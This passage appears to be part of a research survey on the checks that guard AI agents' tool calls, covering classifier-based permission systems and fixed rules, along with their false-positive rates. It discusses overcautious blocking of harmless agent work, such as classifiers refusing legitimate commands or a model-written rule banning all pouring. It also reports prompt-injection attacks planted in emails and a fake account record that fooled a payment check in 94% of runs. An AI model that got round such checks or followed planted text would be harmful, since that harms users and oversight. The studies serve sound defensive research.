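Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a project's own tool destroys a file, and paired each with a harmless version that had the same request and command. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, and it blocked the necessary command in 3.9% of the harmless versions. But it offered little protection, since 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

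Caper, a permission system for coding agents, first runs each command in an isolated workspace and records which files it changes and which connections it attempts. A model then reads the record and decides whether to allow the command. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the workspace to its earlier state and gives the agent a reason. Caper blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and only 1.0% of the harmless ones. Without the record, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands. Asking the model to predict the effects reduced harm, but it still blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands because a prediction didn't resolve its uncertainty.

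Running the command adds about half a second when Caper allows it. Caper can't undo anything outside the workspace, such as a message to another company's server, so the researchers disabled the network. Within those limits, the approach looks promising for unconventional solutions, because a command that looks strange but changes only the right files gives the model little reason to block it. Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

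### Changes to the rules

Anthropic has both relaxed and tightened auto mode's rules since March. The first version blocked the agent from sending its changes straight to a project's main branch, but the current default rules allow this in the repository where the agent is working. In June, Anthropic began blocking several commands that discard unsaved work, such as `git reset --hard`, unless the user had asked for that.

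That rule was a proxy check, because the command is harmless when there is no unsaved work. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work first and passes the result to the classifier. Another rule blocks a forced deletion when the command identifies its target only by a variable whose value the classifier can't see. The agent can clear that block in seconds by writing out the exact location. Anthropic also lets organizations list the repositories, storage and web domains they trust, so that the classifier stops blocking routine internal work. The August announcement doesn't include a newer false-positive rate, so the effect of most of these changes is unknown.

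A list of trusted places doesn't help when the method itself is unfamiliar. claudehowto (2026), a Japanese troubleshooting blog, describes a complaint from a user whose system required a second agent to countersign the first one's work, with the database enforcing the separation between them. The user said auto mode wrongly classified the countersignature as an agent approving its own work and blocked it. If the account is accurate, a rule meant to protect independent review prevented it in this case. This is a single unconfirmed report, and nobody has measured how often such cases occur.

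Developers can copy a project exactly, so they could test whether blocked actions would have led to better programs. They could take a random sample of blocked actions, run each one in an isolated copy of the project, and let the agent finish the task from there. Reviewers could then judge whether the result was faster, simpler or more reliable than the program the agent produced after the refusal.

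## Fixed rules on AI agents' tool calls

Developers can also check an agent's tool calls with fixed rules in code. Tool calls are the structured requests through which an agent acts on other software, such as a request to send money to a particular account. Unlike a model, a rule always gives the same answer for the same input, and it usually runs in a few milliseconds. But a rule can only test facts that its author thought of and that the system records, and both limits lead to false positives.

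### A rule about pouring

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small programming language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One of their rules is for a simulated household robot controlled by a language model:

- **Trigger:** the robot is about to pour a liquid.
- **Condition:** the target isn't on a list of objects that may get wet.
- **Response:** stop.

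The rule stops the robot from pouring a mug of water onto a laptop. The robot can still water houseplants because they are on the list of permitted objects. Other rules require the user's approval, substitute a different action or prompt the model to re-evaluate the action.

The list is a proxy check, because the rule treats everything missing from it as dangerous. If the rule's author forgot to list the kitchen sink, the robot couldn't empty the mug there. When the researchers had a language model write the rules, it turned a vague instruction about pouring into a ban on all pouring, including watering houseplants.

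With the human-written rules, the robot carried out none of the dangerous tasks in the test. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in 13 of the safe tasks it would otherwise have finished. The perfect safety record is less impressive because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of hazard that they tested.

The researchers also tested rules for an agent that writes and runs code, giving it instructions designed to be risky. The rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers inspected these and judged 58 (17%) harmless. All 58 came from four of the 25 risk categories, and every flag in those four categories was wrong. In ordinary work, where most programs are harmless, a much larger share of flags would probably be wrong.

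A rule that acts earlier can prevent more harm, but it also stops more tasks that would have turned out fine. In *Pro2Guard*, Wang and Sun (2025) use past runs to estimate how likely a household robot is to reach a dangerous state. In one example, putting a fork in a microwave raises the estimated chance of the microwave being switched on with the fork inside to 34%. By that estimate, a monitor that steps in at that point does so unnecessarily about two times in three. When they stopped the robot at an estimated risk of 10%, they prevented 93.6% of unsafe tasks, but the robot completed only 17.54% of its tasks. A more lenient version, which told the robot to reconsider, prevented 65.37% of unsafe tasks, and the robot completed 80.4% of its tasks. The ground-collision system for fighter jets avoids much of this trade-off by waiting until the last moment, which it can do because its recovery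 maneuver nearly always works.

### When the data change before the agent acts

An action that is safe when an agent plans it can be unsafe by the time the agent carries it out. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied guards that check for this just before an agent changes a database. They tested 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access.

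In one example, an agent plans to promote a snapshot (a saved copy of some data) so that other programs will start using it. The snapshot has passed validation and is at version 17. Before the agent acts, another program makes a change that raises the version number to 18. The change could be an audit note or a failed validation, but only a failed validation would make the promotion unsafe.

The researchers compared three guards. The first blocks the action if anything in the system has changed, and the second blocks it if the snapshot's version number has changed. The third tests the safety condition itself and blocks the action unless the snapshot has passed validation, nobody has promoted it yet, policy allows the promotion and the data are intact.

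| Change before the promotion | Still safe? | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, version becomes 18 | No | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Audit note added, version becomes 18 | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Note added to a separate log, version stays 17 | Yes | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Each guard was tested on 3,520 scripted decisions. In 1,600 of them a change had made the action unsafe, in another 1,600 the change was harmless, and in the remaining 320 nothing had changed.

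| Guard | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completion, all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-change | 0 | 1,600 (100%) | 29.0% |
| Version | 0 | 1,280 (80%) | 38.1% |
| Condition | 0 | 0 (0%) | 74.4% |

All three guards were equally safe in this test, so the extra blocks by the any-change and version guards did not improve safety. The completion figures understate the difference between the guards because they include about 700 cases per guard in which the guard correctly blocked the agent but another program had already produced a valid result. Of the 1,920 actions that were safe to carry out, the any-change guard allowed 320, the version guard 640 and the condition guard all 1,920.

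The 80% reflects the mix of changes the researchers chose, in which 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless ones raised the version number, so it isn't an estimate of how often version guards are wrong in practice. In a more realistic test, 16 other programs changed the data at random times. The version guard wrongly blocked 4.8% of all attempts when a tenth of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when seven tenths were. A version guard's false-positive rate therefore depends heavily on how often other programs make harmless edits, which its designer may not control.

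The check has to happen in the same step as the write. When the researchers checked the condition first and wrote to the database afterwards, with the change made in between, all 1,600 unsafe writes went through. The guard also shouldn't rely on the agent for information. In a test with plans from three small language models, one guard that checked version numbers used the number the model had written in its plan. The models sometimes wrote the wrong number, and 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write. There were no unsafe writes when the software recorded the number itself.

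A condition guard can also give a more useful reason for a block. In a separate test where retrying was never safe, agents retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data. That rate fell to 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and were shown the current value.

### Hazards missing from the condition

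The condition guard is only as good as its list of conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that the list didn't cover, and the condition guard let all five through in every trial:

- promoting a snapshot when somebody had just promoted a newer one
- granting access after the approval had expired
- replacing a password or key while another replacement was under way
- deleting a file that a new job had started to use
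- expanding a job after its computing quota had run out

The any-change and version guards stopped the first three hazards because those changed the record the agent was about to edit. All three guards missed the last two hazards, which changed other tables in the database.

The researchers chose these hazards because they were outside the condition, so the result doesn't show how common such gaps are. It does show why a crude proxy like a version guard can be useful, since it can stop a danger nobody listed if that danger changes the version number. But it also blocks every harmless edit that changes the number. The condition guard avoids those false positives because it checks only what its author considered relevant.

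Which guard is better depends on how often unlisted hazards occur. Suppose that for every 1,000 harmless changes to the version number, there are k changes that create an unlisted hazard. With H as the harm from a missed hazard and B as the benefit lost to a wrong block, the version guard is better if

k × H > 1,000 × B.

If k is 1 and the agent can reread the data and retry in one second, the version guard is worth using when a missed hazard takes more than 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) to repair. If a wrong block ruins an hour's work, the repair has to take more than 1,000 hours. A version guard therefore makes sense for permanent deletions that an agent can easily retry, and much less sense for the last step of a long job. Nobody can measure k directly, since it counts hazards nobody has listed, but records of past incidents would give a rough estimate.

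Once somebody has noticed a hazard, adding it to the rule's condition can add little delay. To fix the file-deletion problem, the researchers added a check for other jobs using the file. The check still failed when a job started using the file at the same moment, so they also made the two programs take turns. That stopped every unsafe deletion in the test and increased the typical deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

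### Where the 29.3% figure comes from

In a study that Zheng and colleagues cite, generic safety rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in which agents handle email, payments, workplace chat and travel bookings. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), the original study, applied five rules to recorded runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each rule required approval before a certain type of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out or changing a device's settings.

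At least one rule fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 38%. The rules also fired on 70.1% of successful attacks, in which text planted in an email or document tricked the agent into doing something harmful. If one run in 100 were a successful attack, about 98% of flagged runs would be harmless.

The 29.3% rate is so high mainly because AgentDojo's records contain no approvals. The user gives one instruction at the start and says nothing more, so each rule fires on every action of its type. In the banking tasks, at least one rule fired on 79.2% of harmless runs because the user had asked to move money. The 29.3% therefore shouldn't be read as the false-positive rate of fixed rules in general. In a different set of customer-service tasks, where agents must ask before changing anything, Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission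 before the change in 52.5% of runs. The study also counts only when a rule would have fired, without rerunning the agents to see how many tasks would have failed.

A rule that also checked the account's earlier records did better. It fired only when the recipient had never appeared in them, rather than on every payment. This cut false positives on the banking tasks from 44.0% to 24.0%, but the share of successful attacks caught also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. These figures are for the payment rule alone. The new rule would still fire on a correct first payment to a new supplier.

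The rule was also easy to fool. One planted line that looked like an account record made it accept the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. The researchers changed the rule to trust only the results of lookups the agent had actually made. This defeated the trick without adding false positives or missing more of the original attacks.

*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower false-positive rate on AgentDojo with two rules that use the user's request. A payment or message may go only to a destination that the user named or that is in the organization's directory. High-risk actions, such as deletions, need a matching word in the request. The rules left 91 of 97 user tasks unaffected and blocked 88.9% of the attacks that tried to change something. The researchers tested the rules on the benchmark's own model solutions,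 so they wouldn't have counted a task as affected if the rules blocked only a different correct solution that an agent might have found.

### Solutions that the rules don't allow

*Permission Denied* (2026) gives some idea of how often a strict policy rules out a known solution. It tests coding agents under security settings derived from guidance by NIST, the US standards agency. The policy blocked the original reference solution in 39 of 89 tasks (44%). For 32 of those, the researchers wrote a new solution that obeyed the policy, and the other seven became impossible.

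The policy blocked agents in 14.4% of attempts at the first group of tasks and 51.6% of attempts at the second. Those percentages exclude attempts in which agents expected a block and never tried the forbidden action. They also don't show that the blocks caused failures, since harder tasks had both more blocks and more failures.

Finer rules can sometimes allow more than crude ones. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that generates a policy for each task, and notes that the generator may not foresee every valid way to do the task. An agent using these policies failed at most two more tasks out of 20 than it did without them. A simpler system could only allow or forbid each tool for the whole task. Allowing email would have meant allowing any message to anybody, so the system often forbade it unless the request clearly required it. A rule that limits the recipients could let the agent send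 the messages the task requires.

Blocking can also help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that a forbidden change may go through without an error and leave the data in the wrong state, so the task fails without the agent noticing. A fixed rule prevents this only if the recorded data show whether the change is forbidden. The agent also has to find another way to finish the task after a block. In tests reported in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), two small models succeeded in at most 21% of runs that included a block.

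### Which rules can be enforced exactly

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a check on tool calls can enforce without any misses or false positives. Ray's example is an assistant that sends emails and payments under three rules:

1. Never email personal information to anyone outside an approved list.
2. Never pay one recipient more than a set amount in a day.
3. Send nothing after the user withdraws permission.

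A check can enforce the second and third rules exactly, because each violation happens at a definite step that the check can identify from its records beforehand. For the daily limit, the check keeps a running total for each recipient and blocks only payments that would push that total over the limit.

A check that must allow or block each tool call as it is made can't enforce some rules without also blocking acceptable calls. Suppose every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The check must act before the confirmation can arrive, so it may allow a payment that is never confirmed or block one that would have been. It could enforce the rule if it could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but an agent's tool call often takes effect immediately and can't be undone.

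The first rule has a different problem because it depends on judging whether an email contains personal information, and that judgement is sometimes wrong. Ray applies a standard statistical result that, for any given miss rate, the available information sets a lowest possible false-positive rate. Combining several checks that use the same information can't beat that limit, but better information can, which is why the payment rule improved when it used account records.

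"Exactly" refers to the rule as written, which may describe the danger poorly. If the daily limit is $500, the check blocks every correct payment of $600, and in Ray's theory none of those blocks is an error. In the database study, the condition guard enforced its written condition perfectly and still let five hazards through. If a rule forbids a better action that its writer didn't foresee, perfect enforcement blocks that action every time.

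Ray also measured the trade-off for rules that depend on judgement, using 23 language models to judge 97 harmless and 35 malicious instructions. A method meant to keep the miss rate below 5% blocked everything, probably because each calibration used only 17 or 18 malicious examples, fewer than the 19 that a 5% limit needs. With a 10% limit, one of the better models still blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

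Such tests can't fully predict how a check will perform in use, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Two agents that behave identically without a check can react differently to a block, and one may stop safely while the other tries something worse. Ray therefore reran a small agent on AgentDojo's attack tests with a check in place. The check blocked 78% of calls. Successful attacks fell from 4.7% to 0.4% of runs, and completed tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a smaller paired comparison, 34 attacks succeeded only without the check, but five succeeded only with it.
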